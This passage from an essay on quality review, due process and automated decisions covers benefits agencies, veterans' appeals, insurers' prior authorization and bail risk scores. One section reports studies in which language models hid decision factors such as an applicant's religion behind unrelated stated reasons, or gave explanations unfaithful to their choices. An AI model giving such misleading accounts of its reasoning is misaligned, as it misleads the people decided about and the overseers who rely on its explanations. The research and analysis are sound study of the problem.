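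The puzzle persisted after the 1980s. Warshawsky and Marchand report that the agency measured its state examiners' accuracy at more than 97 per cent every year from 2010 to 2014, while judges allowed between 54 and 70 per cent of appeals. They blame the judges, and estimate that unwarranted awards between 2005 and 2014 will cost more than $72 billion over the recipients' lifetimes. Some direct evidence supports their view. Reviewers of 1,022 hearing decisions were 40 per cent more likely to disagree with an award than with a refusal.

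The two measures use different standards, though. If reviewers considered 3 per cent of the 100,000 imaginary refusals wrong, there would be 3,000 mistakes. Even if all those claimants appealed, the judges' 5,300 reversals would include at least 2,300 refusals that the agency's reviewers considered correct. A judge may see new medical evidence and meet the claimant in person, whereas a reviewer asks whether the examiner made a sound decision on the file. Whether the judges look too generous or the examiners look careless therefore depends on which standard is treated as correct.

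### How many files to check

A random sample of all decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed, gives a better estimate of accuracy. Ideally, reviewers should decide each file without seeing the original result, because it is easy to agree with an answer they have already seen.

The sample needed for 95 per cent confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the margin of error. To measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within one percentage point, an organisation needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01², or about 1,825 files. At an hour each, that is roughly a year's work for one person. A margin of two points needs only 457 files. The number hardly changes whether the organisation makes 50,000 decisions a year or five million, but comparing offices to the same precision takes 1,825 files from each.

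A sample like this measures errors well but corrects very few of them. In a programme with 1.25 million claims a year and a 5 per cent error rate, reviewers would find about 91 of the 62,500 mistakes. To reduce errors overall, the programme has to learn why those 91 happened and fix the causes. An organisation can also review more of the kinds of case that most often go wrong, but it should keep those results separate, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

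### Mashaw's case for internal checks

In "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974), Mashaw argued for checking that decisions are accurate and consistent, because such checks can also help people who never appeal. At the time, he thought courts should police these checks, so that an agency's failure to run them properly could count against its procedures.

His later article *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) is more cautious. It discusses the agency's weak checks on its hearing judges. Reviewers noted only fairly clear errors, looked at awards after it was too late to correct them, and did not send mistakes back to the judge responsible.

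An average disability claim was worth about $30,000 and cost the agency less than $500 to decide. On these figures, one more percentage point of accuracy would be worth $300 a claim, enough to justify raising administrative spending by 60 per cent. Mashaw distrusted this calculation because a benefit paid by mistake moves money from one person to another without destroying it, so the harm depends on who gets it. Paying an Olympic champion or refusing someone in a coma is a terrible mistake, but he thought society loses little from a wrong decision about a man of 55 with high blood pressure and a bad back, who is close to the legal line either way. The man himself still loses the whole benefit if he is wrongly refused, however close his case was.

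If most hearings involve such close cases, improving accuracy there takes a lot of resources and achieves little. Mashaw concluded that quality assurance would achieve much more at the earlier stages, where examiners also decide the clear cases and reviewers can work quickly without threatening a judge's independence.

He still thought inconsistency at hearings did damage, because people lose faith in a programme that treats similar cases differently. But more checking would not fix it where reviewers couldn't say which answer was right. A quota requiring each judge to grant about 35 per cent of claims would nearly eliminate the differences in award rates, but it would make claimants compete for a benefit that the law promises to each of them individually. Panels of judges would cost more. The grid, which settled some of these close cases by rule, seemed to him a more reasonable compromise.

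Mashaw also questioned the agency's practice of reviewing awards only after payments began. In his hypothetical, judges decide 100,000 cases a year and an award lasts 60 months. Reviewing decisions before payment prevents errors in 2 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent for reviewing them afterwards. Preventing those extra 1,000 errors means 60,000 more months of correct payment. Holding up 5 per cent of cases for three months delays at most 15,000 months of payment, so the benefit of reviewing first seems to far outweigh the delay.

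In this example, however, reviewers who see 5,000 files can prevent 2,000 errors only if they find mistakes in 40 per cent of them, or if knowing about the review makes judges more careful in the other 95,000 cases. Mashaw conceded that his figures might be unrealistic.

He worried more that selective checking would bias decisions. If reviewers look mainly at awards, examiners learn that refusing is safer. Political pressure may lead an agency to focus on awards even when the evidence doesn't justify it. In some groups of disability cases in the late 1970s, regional reviewers had found 20 per cent more errors in refusals than in awards. By 2015, according to Warshawsky and Marchand, the agency was automatically reviewing half of the state agencies' awards before paying them. That policy is defensible, because appeals catch so few mistaken awards. But an organisation that checks one kind of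 decision more heavily should at least know how often each kind is wrong.

By 1980 Mashaw doubted that courts were the best supervisors of this work. He imagined an independent "super-bureau" that would monitor benefits agencies, hear complaints about their systems and give them binding advice.

Greenberg thought managers were the problem. He called the disability programme a "lawless example" and was appalled that Mashaw held it up as a model. In his experience, managers pressed judges to decide more cases and never asked whether the decisions were right. The agency tried to discipline one judge whose only failing was not finishing more than twenty cases a month, although the average in 1965 had been about nine. The board that heard the case refused to punish him.

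Greenberg also suspected that the high reversal rate had suited the agency. He thought strict examiners reassured taxpayers while generous judges placated the claimants who complained most, so "everyone went home happy". As word of the reversals spread, more people appealed. The programme had begun with 35 referees and 6,000 appeals. By 1982 it had more than 800 judges, who could not keep up with 320,000 requests for a hearing. If the reversals did suit the agency, better statistics would not have helped much, because the people who received them had little reason to act.

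### A test on veterans' appeals

The argument was largely theoretical until researchers obtained records from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans whom the government has refused benefits, mostly for disabilities. Its roughly 90 judges historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, or more than two each per working day. From 1998 the Board picked draft decisions at random and had a team of its best attorneys review them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. The Board aimed to reduce both appeals to the courts and remands, in which a court sends a case back for another decision.

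Drafts were chosen for the team's review at random, so the Board had unintentionally run an experiment. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, who had run the Board's quality review office, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among more than 500,000 cases. The reviewed decisions did no better. A remand rate is no better than a reversal rate as a measure of error, but the rates of two randomly chosen groups can be compared because the same kinds of people appeal in both. The companion statistical paper, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), gives precise estimates from nearly 600,000 cases, of which the team reviewed 5 to 10 per cent, and finds no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

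This is probably because the same team also produced the Board's accuracy score. Every error it recorded made the Board look worse to Congress, and for over a decade the Board reported accuracy between 91 and 95 per cent. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions the team had passed as error-free, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Appealed cases are not typical, so this rate can't be generalised to all decisions, but it suggests that the team defined error very narrowly.

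If the reviews taught judges to write better decisions generally, the unreviewed cases would have improved too, and the experiment's comparison would have missed that improvement. Later figures show little sign of it. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress on behalf of its audit office that the court had sent back about 80 per cent of appealed decisions over the previous three years, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately.

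The Board reviewed about 300 cases a month, enough to estimate its yearly accuracy rate to within roughly 1.5 percentage points. But reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", most of the team had to agree on each one, and the judge could then ignore the finding. Auditors could not verify the published rate in two of the four years they examined. The Board also did not check whether its judges were consistent with one another, and it rejected a recommendation to study this.

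Ames and colleagues conclude that neither courts nor managers can fix mass decisions alone. They recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the system, and internal management. This seems right, and it answers part of Greenberg's objection while keeping Mashaw's insight. Managers can see patterns that a court deciding one appeal cannot, but outsiders should define what counts as an error and have access to the sample. An employer or lender that audits itself has the same conflict of interest as the Board, so by analogy it needs the same outside check.

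Mashaw's idea is also spreading beyond agencies. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process should require courts to monitor and improve how they handle mass cases such as evictions and debt collection, where most defendants have no lawyer and cannot make much use of a hearing.

### Software that checks decisions

The Social Security Administration's appeals office took internal checking furthest. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff began by mapping about 2,000 types of decision that the rules allowed and recording why courts sent cases back. Colour-coded tables then showed where each type of error was common. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result but occasionally did not. Training and clearer instructions can fix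 this problem.

The office then built Insight, a program that scans a draft or finished hearing decision and flags about 30 possible problems. For example, it can check the age rule cited in the decision against the claimant's date of birth. Under the grid, citing the wrong age rule could decide a claim. Insight does not recommend a result, and staff have to judge whether each flag matters.

The early figures were encouraging. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) reports an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals stage. Supervisors returned 12.6 per cent of cases for quality problems when analysts had used Insight, and 21.5 per cent when they had not. Users recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users, and finished 4.7 days sooner.

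Using the program was voluntary, though, so careful analysts may have been more likely to choose it. Random assignment, as at the Veterans' Board, would have ruled this out. The agency also stopped tracking the results after five months because updating the reports took too much work, and the auditors could not tell whether Insight had improved hearing decisions or reduced remands. Some users said its flags were inaccurate. The federal data catalogue still listed the program, under *INSIGHT*, in March 2025.

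Other tools changed the order of work but not the outcome. One grouped similar appeals for staff to handle together, which appeared to save time and rework. Another estimated each claimant's chance of winning and moved likely winners up the queue. It flagged 10 per cent of cases as likely awards, when normally only about 3 per cent won in full. Because adjudicators never saw the predictions, this overestimate affected who waited longer but did not prejudice any decision.

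Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such programs are best understood as management tools, and that courts are badly placed to supervise them because they see only occasional individual cases. The veterans' study shows the risk of leaving supervision entirely to the agency. It is also a mistake to assume that checking software can replace the people who use it. Jack Smalligan, who helps lead a task force on the subject, says in the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* that the agency should not cut staff on that assumption before putting safeguards in place.

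### Software that decides

When software makes the decision itself, a fault usually affects everyone in the same position, as Robodebt's averaging formula did. Such errors are easy to find by sampling, because reviewers who find one bad case can use it to identify the others, but they may persist for years if decisions are checked only through individual appeals.

Equally accurate programs can also make different mistakes, which is why Creel and Hellman suggested choosing between them at random. Suppose two programs each make the wrong yes-or-no decision for about 5 per cent of applicants. Their decisions will never differ if they are wrong about the same applicants, but will differ for about 9.5 per cent of applicants if their errors are independent, and about 10 per cent if they are never wrong about the same applicant. An employer could therefore replace one program with the other and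 report the same accuracy, even though the result would change for almost one applicant in ten.

A language model can give conflicting answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes from real cases and asked leading models of the time which side should win. The models sometimes gave a different answer when asked exactly the same question again, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible.

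Tests from 2026 differ widely on how often models change their verdicts, and the difference seems to depend mostly on how close the cases are. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed between 2 and 9 per cent of their verdicts on repetition. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 per cent of individual results changed, but the model was comparing the work of two rivals chosen because they were almost evenly matched. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one model five times on a set of grading decisions. About 3 per cent of verdicts changed, all in close cases like those of Mashaw's marginal claimants, where the model had put the probability near 50 per cent.

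Models can be very consistent when a rule settles the answer. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on immigration rules with clear thresholds, such as a filing deadline or a minimum income, and added emotional stories to the files. The stories changed outcomes by an average of 0.8 per cent, and had no effect on six of the models. Some programs designed only to choose between options are also consistent on harder questions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had five such programs judge 50 items twice. Four made identical choices both times, and the fifth repeated its choice 96 per cent of the time.

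A model that passes a repeat test may still give different answers when another part of the system changes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent the same cases and instructions to the same model through two hosting services, and the verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases. In each of the other 62, at least one service must have given a wrong answer, so the two error rates average at least 11 per cent. An organisation that switches hosting companies to save money could change many people's results, even if it keeps the same model.

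Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked several models 30 questions about contracts, twelve times each. One small model answered 17 of the questions correctly every time, but it gave the same wrong answer every time to two other questions. A score that measured only consistency would have counted those two as successes.

Models should be compared with people, who are also inconsistent. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) asked language models, physicians and psychologists whether to grant disability certification to people with neurodevelopmental disorders. Both the models and the experts were inconsistent. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but the scores were unrelated to how consistent the decisions were, so a modest tone is not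 a reason to trust a model's decision.

The repeat rates for models can't be compared directly with the 10 to 90 per cent range among hearing judges, though they look small beside it, because they compare a model with itself and the range compares different judges. It would be fairer to compare a model with a different model, or with the same model on another service.

Software has a great advantage here because it can decide the same file again without remembering it. An organisation can run a few hundred old cases several times, swap the order of the two sides' arguments, and repeat the test on the exact service it plans to use. It can also vary how well each side argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by giving 20 model set-ups the same legal disputes, with arguments written by other models. Reviewers still need to settle the right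 answers separately, or software that consistently makes the same mistakes will score well.

Repeated runs are useful in live cases too. If a model would refuse a particular applicant in 30 per cent of runs, there is about an 83 per cent chance that five runs will not all agree. When they disagree, the organisation can send the file to a person instead of letting chance decide it. It should also record which version of the model it used, because suppliers update their models and nobody could repeat the decision later without knowing the version.

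## Notice, reasons, appeal and human review

Quality assurance corrects only the few files that reviewers happen to read. Everyone else has to notice the mistake and fight it themselves.

Suppose a benefits agency's software credits a woman with the wages of somebody who shares her name, and stops her disability payments. To get them back she has to do five things, in this order:

| Step | A sufficient version | An empty version |
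| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn that the agency made a decision, and how | A letter before the payments stop, with the result, the software's part in it and the deadline for a reply | A payment that fails to arrive, or a line in the terms of use about "automated tools" |
| See the data and the reasons | The wage record, where it came from, and the rule that it triggered | "You no longer meet our criteria" |
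| Add or correct facts | A way to send payslips, followed by a fresh decision on the corrected record | An upload page for documents that nobody reads |
| Reach someone able to change the result | An official who can see the whole file and reverse the decision | A call centre whose staff can only repeat the result |
| Get a remedy | Back pay, and a correction to every office that received the false record | An apology and an invitation to apply again |

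Someone who never sees the wage record can't know that payslips would help. The Boston mother in Simon's account did hand over the school letter, but nobody in her caseworker's unit could act on it.

The early steps can take so little effort that a head teacher could complete them in a corridor. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that before a public school suspends a pupil for ten days or less, it must tell him the charge, aloud or in writing. If he denies it, the school must explain its evidence and hear his side. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* treats the case as a fair statement of the core of due process, and argues that all but the most trivial or routine cases also need a human decider and an appeal. Pasquale adds an old rule from *Morgan v. United States*, that whoever hears a case must also decide it. Even a kind official would break that rule by typing a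 person's story into a program and reading out the answer.

### Why deciders must give reasons

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the law demands reasons from officials because nobody can inspect their thoughts. The argument is a reply to defenders of opaque software, who often point out that human minds are opaque too. Nobody expects an official's written reasons to describe his thoughts accurately, but having to write them changes what he can do.

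Having to give a reason restrains an official even if the reason is a pretext. Strandburg quotes another scholar's remark that "hypocrisy has a civilising force". An official who dislikes a claimant's manner, for example, can't give that as his ground for refusing her. He has to find a ground in the rules and the file, and there may not be one. If he writes that she missed an appointment, she can produce proof that she attended, and a reviewer can check whether he excused other people who missed theirs.

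Software has no reputation to protect, so the discipline of having to give reasons must work on the people who build and use it. Strandburg thinks much of that discipline is still possible. Designers can explain what outcome a tool predicts, what data they trained it on and how they tested it, even if nobody can follow how it combines hundreds of facts. Having to defend those choices may expose a bad one, such as using arrests for any offence as a measure of serious crime.

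Two safeguards are harder to replace. People who write an ordinary rule can read it and imagine cases where it would go wrong, but they can't do this with a model whose logic they can't read. An official handling an unusual case also can't tell whether the tool's output reflects what makes it unusual.

Strandburg accepts that part of the argument for giving reasons is weaker for private firms. A government owes citizens reasons partly because it acts on their behalf, which a bank does not. For firms, she relies on general norms of fair treatment, laws against discrimination and fraud, and customers' leverage.

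### Explaining a system and explaining one decision

An organisation can explain its system well but its individual decisions badly, or the reverse. Explaining a system means describing its goal, data and accuracy and saying who approved it, while explaining a decision means identifying which facts about the person mattered and what would have changed the result.

The woman whose wages were recorded wrongly needs to see the wage record. Hearing that the software is 98 per cent accurate doesn't help her. But if the agency had told the software to treat every gap in a work history as a sign of fraud, she would learn only that she had a gap from an explanation of her own case. Someone would have to examine the whole system to judge whether the rule made sense.

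Strandburg describes a proposal by Talia Gillis and Josh Simons that institutions should justify their models to regulators and other public bodies, not to individuals. That would deal with bad rules better than thousands of letters explaining individual decisions could, but it would do little about wrong facts, which the person concerned is often best placed to spot. A 2022 Canadian bill instead called for explanations to individuals that include "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction" (quoted in Babic and Cohen 2024).

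Even a complete explanation may not settle whether a rule is good. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas distinguish three reasons for wanting explanations, which are to have them for their own sake, to help people act, and to let people judge the basis of a decision. They warn that this judgment depends on intuition, which often fails when a model relies on a pattern nobody would have expected. A regulator then has to look for other evidence that the pattern is acceptable.

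### Whether AI models give their real reasons

A language model can write a fluent explanation of any decision in seconds, but a decision letter that uses this explanation may state a reason that had little to do with the output.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether models cite the attributes that influence their decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and counted how often a model accepted one version and rejected the other. If the changes went mostly in one direction, the attribute was influencing decisions. They called the influence hidden if the model cited the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

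All seven models tested had hidden influences, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage points. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, but approved the other after finding that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

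The rejected man would probably have found his explanation convincing and started paying off his debts. The hidden effects of sex and race in the study favoured women and minority applicants, although Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other details in the applications may have affected which groups were favoured. They also use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or not.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give some grounds for optimism. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign, and to explain each answer. Other models then had to predict what the first model would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two details. If the explanations were honest guides, they should have improved the predictions. The measure was

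gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) ÷ (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, they remove a quarter of the possible errors, so the gain is 25 per cent.

Gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had reached the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

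But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, and the rate was around 7 per cent for leading models. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

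People who lose usually want to know what would have changed the result, and models answer that question badly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found that models could easily describe a change that would reverse their decision when the change could be of any size. That is about as helpful as telling someone who earns $30,000 a year that she would qualify if she earned $300,000. When the models had to find a small change, it often didn't reverse the decision.

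*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten older open models on simple reading tasks. Each model suggested a change meant to reverse its answer. Larger models' suggestions worked more often, by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Prompting was a less reliable way to improve explanations. When the researchers told models to identify their key reasons first, the explanations looked more like human ones but were less faithful to what the models did.

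*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that both the answer and the explanation can vary from one run to the next.

An organisation should test a stated reason before sending it. If the letter will give low income as the reason for a refusal, staff can raise the income in a copy of the file and run it through the software again. If the result is still a refusal, low income was not the whole reason and may not have been a reason at all. Staff can also change facts that should not matter, such as religion, and see whether the result changes.

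The organisation should then be bound by the reason it gives. If the woman proves that the wages were not hers, the agency should restore her payments or start again with a new notice. It should not be able to continue the same case on another ground it finds in the file. This would give the letter some of the force that Strandburg sees in a human official's reasons, however the model reached its decision.

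### How many people appeal

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people, 4 per cent of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the cases they see. Then 200 people appeal, 160 get the right result, and 4,840 wrongful refusals stand. If reviewers corrected every case they saw, only 40 more people would get the right result. Preventing 3.2 per cent of the wrongful refusals would help as many people as the whole appeals system does.

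Some real rates are close to the invented ones. American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving an expensive treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, covers private plans within Medicare, the public scheme for older and disabled people. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly. That is about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million uncontested refusals. As with the disability hearings, the success rate doesn't show how many of the uncontested refusals were mistakes.

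Appeal rates vary widely by setting, from 1.6 per cent at one insurer to 19.9 per cent at another. About half of the people refused disability benefits in 1981 asked for a reconsideration, perhaps because a lasting income was at stake. Rejected job applicants have less to gain from an appeal and no doctor to file it for them, so I would not expect many of them to appeal.

Appeals can still help people who did not appeal. If 40 of the 160 corrected cases involved wages that belonged to someone with the same name, the agency can search its records for every other match that was made on name alone. A proper remedy should include this search.

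### When a human reviewer helps

Many laws, including the GDPR's Article 22, rely on people to catch software errors, but the evidence on whether this works is not encouraging. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, cites work by the legal scholar Aziz Huq as reason to believe that letting officials override an algorithm produces no better results than relying on the algorithm alone. The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where reviewers checked human work, also found no appreciable benefit from the review.

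An organisation can pay for human review without reducing the number of errors. Suppose software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrides it 60 times. If 30 overrides correct a mistake and 30 replace a right answer with a wrong one, there are still 50 errors.

A human reviewer who almost always agrees with the software can miss most of its errors. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and she overrides it in 2 per cent, she misses at least three-fifths of its errors, even if every override is right.

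Which errors a human reviewer can catch depends on what she knows about how the decision was made. Strandburg points out that a court can apply a fixed limit on drivers' blood alcohol without knowing why the limit was set there, but a judge can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing what the recommendation already takes into account. Similarly, Bell argues that an official who doesn't know how much weight the software gave to a fact can't tell whether it gave enough. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know whether a score already reflects a claimant's time in hospital may count it twice or not at all.

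Time also limits what a human reviewer can check. A reviewer with 200 files to finish in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. She could compare a date of birth with a birth certificate in that time, but she couldn't read a long medical report. An organisation that expects her to find errors of judgment has to give her fewer files.

A human reviewer needs to be able to disagree with an AI tool without being penalized for it. The Center for Progressive Reform describes how staff at the US housing department used an AI tool to review more than a thousand sections of regulations. Managers presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. Those decisions were about regulations, not individuals, but the same arrangement would do serious harm in a benefits office, where a tired official could avoid work by agreeing. Asking for a short written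 reason whether the official agrees or disagrees would remove that incentive.

Outside review may lead insurers to reverse more of their own refusals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare's private plans, compared with 47 per cent in private plans under Medicaid, the scheme for people with low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare is the only one of the three where a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers look harder at their own decisions first. The three markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

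An organisation can test its reviewers by secretly adding 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations to their work, along with some files with correct recommendations, and counting how many of each they overturn. It can also hide the recommendation from a random half of the reviewers to see how much it sways the other half. It should not send decisions on the planted files to real people.

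### Whether the protections cost too much

Letters, reviewers and appeals cost money, and could use up what an organisation saves by automating. Whether they do depends mostly on how many people appeal.

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses 30,000 of them. Software saves it $40 a claim, or $4 million a year. A proper notice costs $2 and a human review costs $200. If 4 per cent of the people refused ask for a review, the notices cost $60,000 and the reviews $240,000, which together is 7.5 per cent of the saving. If half ask, as in the disability programme, notices and reviews take about three-quarters of the saving. If about two-thirds ask, they take all of it.

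The protections look affordable partly because most people don't use them, and relying on that is uncomfortable. But this objection includes only the agency's costs. If the 1,200 reviews at the lower rate corrected just 100 wrongful refusals worth $5,000 each, people would gain $500,000 from protections that cost $300,000. An agency that gets many justified appeals can also reduce its costs by making fewer mistakes.

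Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that if software took over paperwork, agency employees could spend some of the time saved with the people whose cases they handle. He cites an estimate that American federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

A government could also try paying people to give up their right to appeal. Pasquale imagines a disability scheme that offers recipients an extra $20 a month if they let it monitor their social media and accept a program's verdict on whether they are fit for work, with no appeal. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce this deal, though a libertarian would say people should be free to take it. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a government can't create an entitlement and exclude due process protections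 from it, and a side deal would have much the same effect.

I think Pasquale is right, partly because the recipient can't tell whether the bargain is worth taking. If her benefit is $1,000 a month and a wrongful decision would cost her a year of it, the extra $240 a year is a bad deal once the yearly risk of a mistake exceeds 2 per cent, and she has no way of knowing that risk. The people most tempted by an extra $20 a month are also the ones who can least afford to lose the rest of their benefit.

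### Can existing law cope?

Bell and Coglianese, writing in the same issue of the same journal, disagree about whether American administrative law can absorb all this.

Coglianese thinks an agency that uses an algorithm can mostly meet the law's transparency requirements, because the law has never demanded complete transparency. The agency could describe the type of algorithm, state its objective and show that it meets that objective at least as well as the existing process. Similarly, he says, an official who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Courts also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

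Bell sees a more basic conflict, because the law expects agencies to judge people individually by criteria they have announced. In *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998), the national labour board had announced one standard of proof for employers who doubted that a union still had majority support, but applied a stricter one in practice. The Supreme Court held that this was improper even if the board applied the stricter standard consistently. Bell argues that a learning algorithm does the same thing, because it creates and applies its own undisclosed standard.

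Publishing the standard might not be enough to make it acceptable. Bell imagines an algorithm that links lorry drivers' accidents to their credit scores, certain genes and a family history of alcohol abuse. If an agency turned this into a licensing rule, he expects courts would ask what a credit score has to do with driving. Drivers would also have a reason to improve their credit instead of their driving.

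He also doubts that predictions should be used to settle what happened in the past. If someone's screensaver is blue 90 per cent of the time, blue is a good guess for tomorrow. But if a witness saw what colour it was at 9.33 last night, it makes sense to ask the witness.

The thermometer comparison seems to me to work for only some decisions. A thermometer measures what the food rule is about, and anyone who doubts the reading can use another one. A device that measured how many pounds the warehouse loader could lift would be similar. A program that predicted from his postcode and prescriptions whether he deserved a pension would not, because the law never made postcode or prescriptions the test. Coglianese's approach suits software that measures a fact the law has already specified. Bell's objection applies when the software supplies the criteria, or when the case is about a past event.

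Validation is also harder than the comparison suggests. Coglianese proposes that people and software decide the same randomly chosen cases and that experts review the disagreements. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, similarly want agencies to decide a random set of cases manually so that courts and the public can compare the results. This is a good idea, but the human benchmark may be poor. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of one Social Security office where hearing judges' award rates still differed as widely as in 1982. Even if software matched those judges' average, we would not know which of them were right.

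Courts may not see the problem if software shapes the file that reaches them. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* warns that officials' systems influence what enters the official record judges rely on. If a form has no box for the claimant's explanation, a judge may never learn that she gave one.

Coglianese expects automation to pass the *Eldridge* test easily, because it promises fewer errors at lower cost and the test gives no weight to listening. He sees that omission as a serious gap and proposes a right to human empathy, with officials who listen and help while software decides. He opposes a right to a human decision because it would bring back human inconsistency. Pasquale would reject that division of labour. He draws on an argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that whoever judges should also be someone who could be judged.

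If the software is more accurate, Coglianese has a strong case for letting it make the initial decision. But besides listening sympathetically to the woman with somebody else's wages on her record, an official must at least be able to correct the record, order a new decision and keep her payments going until it arrives.

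## Decisions by courts

A criminal court decides whether someone did what the prosecutor alleges and, if he did, what he deserves. Both questions concern blame, and nobody can look up the answer to the second in a table. Courts are therefore the natural setting for moral judgment. Applying Mashaw's whole standard to courts is still an argument by analogy, because he studied an agency whose managers could give examiners orders, whereas a court administrator can't tell a judge how to rule. But due process binds courts directly, so nobody has to argue that they owe people a fair procedure, as they would with a private firm.

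But much of what courts do is very different from a trial. Most American defendants plead guilty, and a judge may make the first decision about bail without a hearing.

### Bail on a paper file

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges in four Utah counties made pretrial release decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history she chose to look up. She then decided whether to release the person, set cash bail or keep him in jail. Neither the defendant nor any lawyer took part. A later hearing could change the decision but couldn't undo the time already spent in jail, and someone held for even a week can lose his job.

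In a randomly chosen share of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It combines the defendant's age with eight facts about his criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a violent one. A local table then converts the ratings into a recommendation on whether to release him. That table contains a policy choice about how much risk is too much, so someone with public authority should make the choice and publish it.

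A score suits bail better than most of a court's work, because much of the bail decision is a prediction. In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the law allowed bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime, so they could not penalize him for refusing to admit guilt. But someone still has to decide whether a given risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted.

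### What happened when judges got scores

The early hopes came from a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, they trained a program on past bail cases from New York City and estimated what would have happened if the program had made the decisions. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime.

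Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Among the people a lenient judge had released, the program could pick the riskiest to jail until it matched a strict judge's jailing rate, and the researchers could count from the records how many crimes that would have prevented. However, the result assumes that the program's choices take effect, and real judges can ignore them.

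Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined how judges in Kentucky responded after the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Using data on more than a million cases, Stevenson found that judges changed the bail they set but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly.

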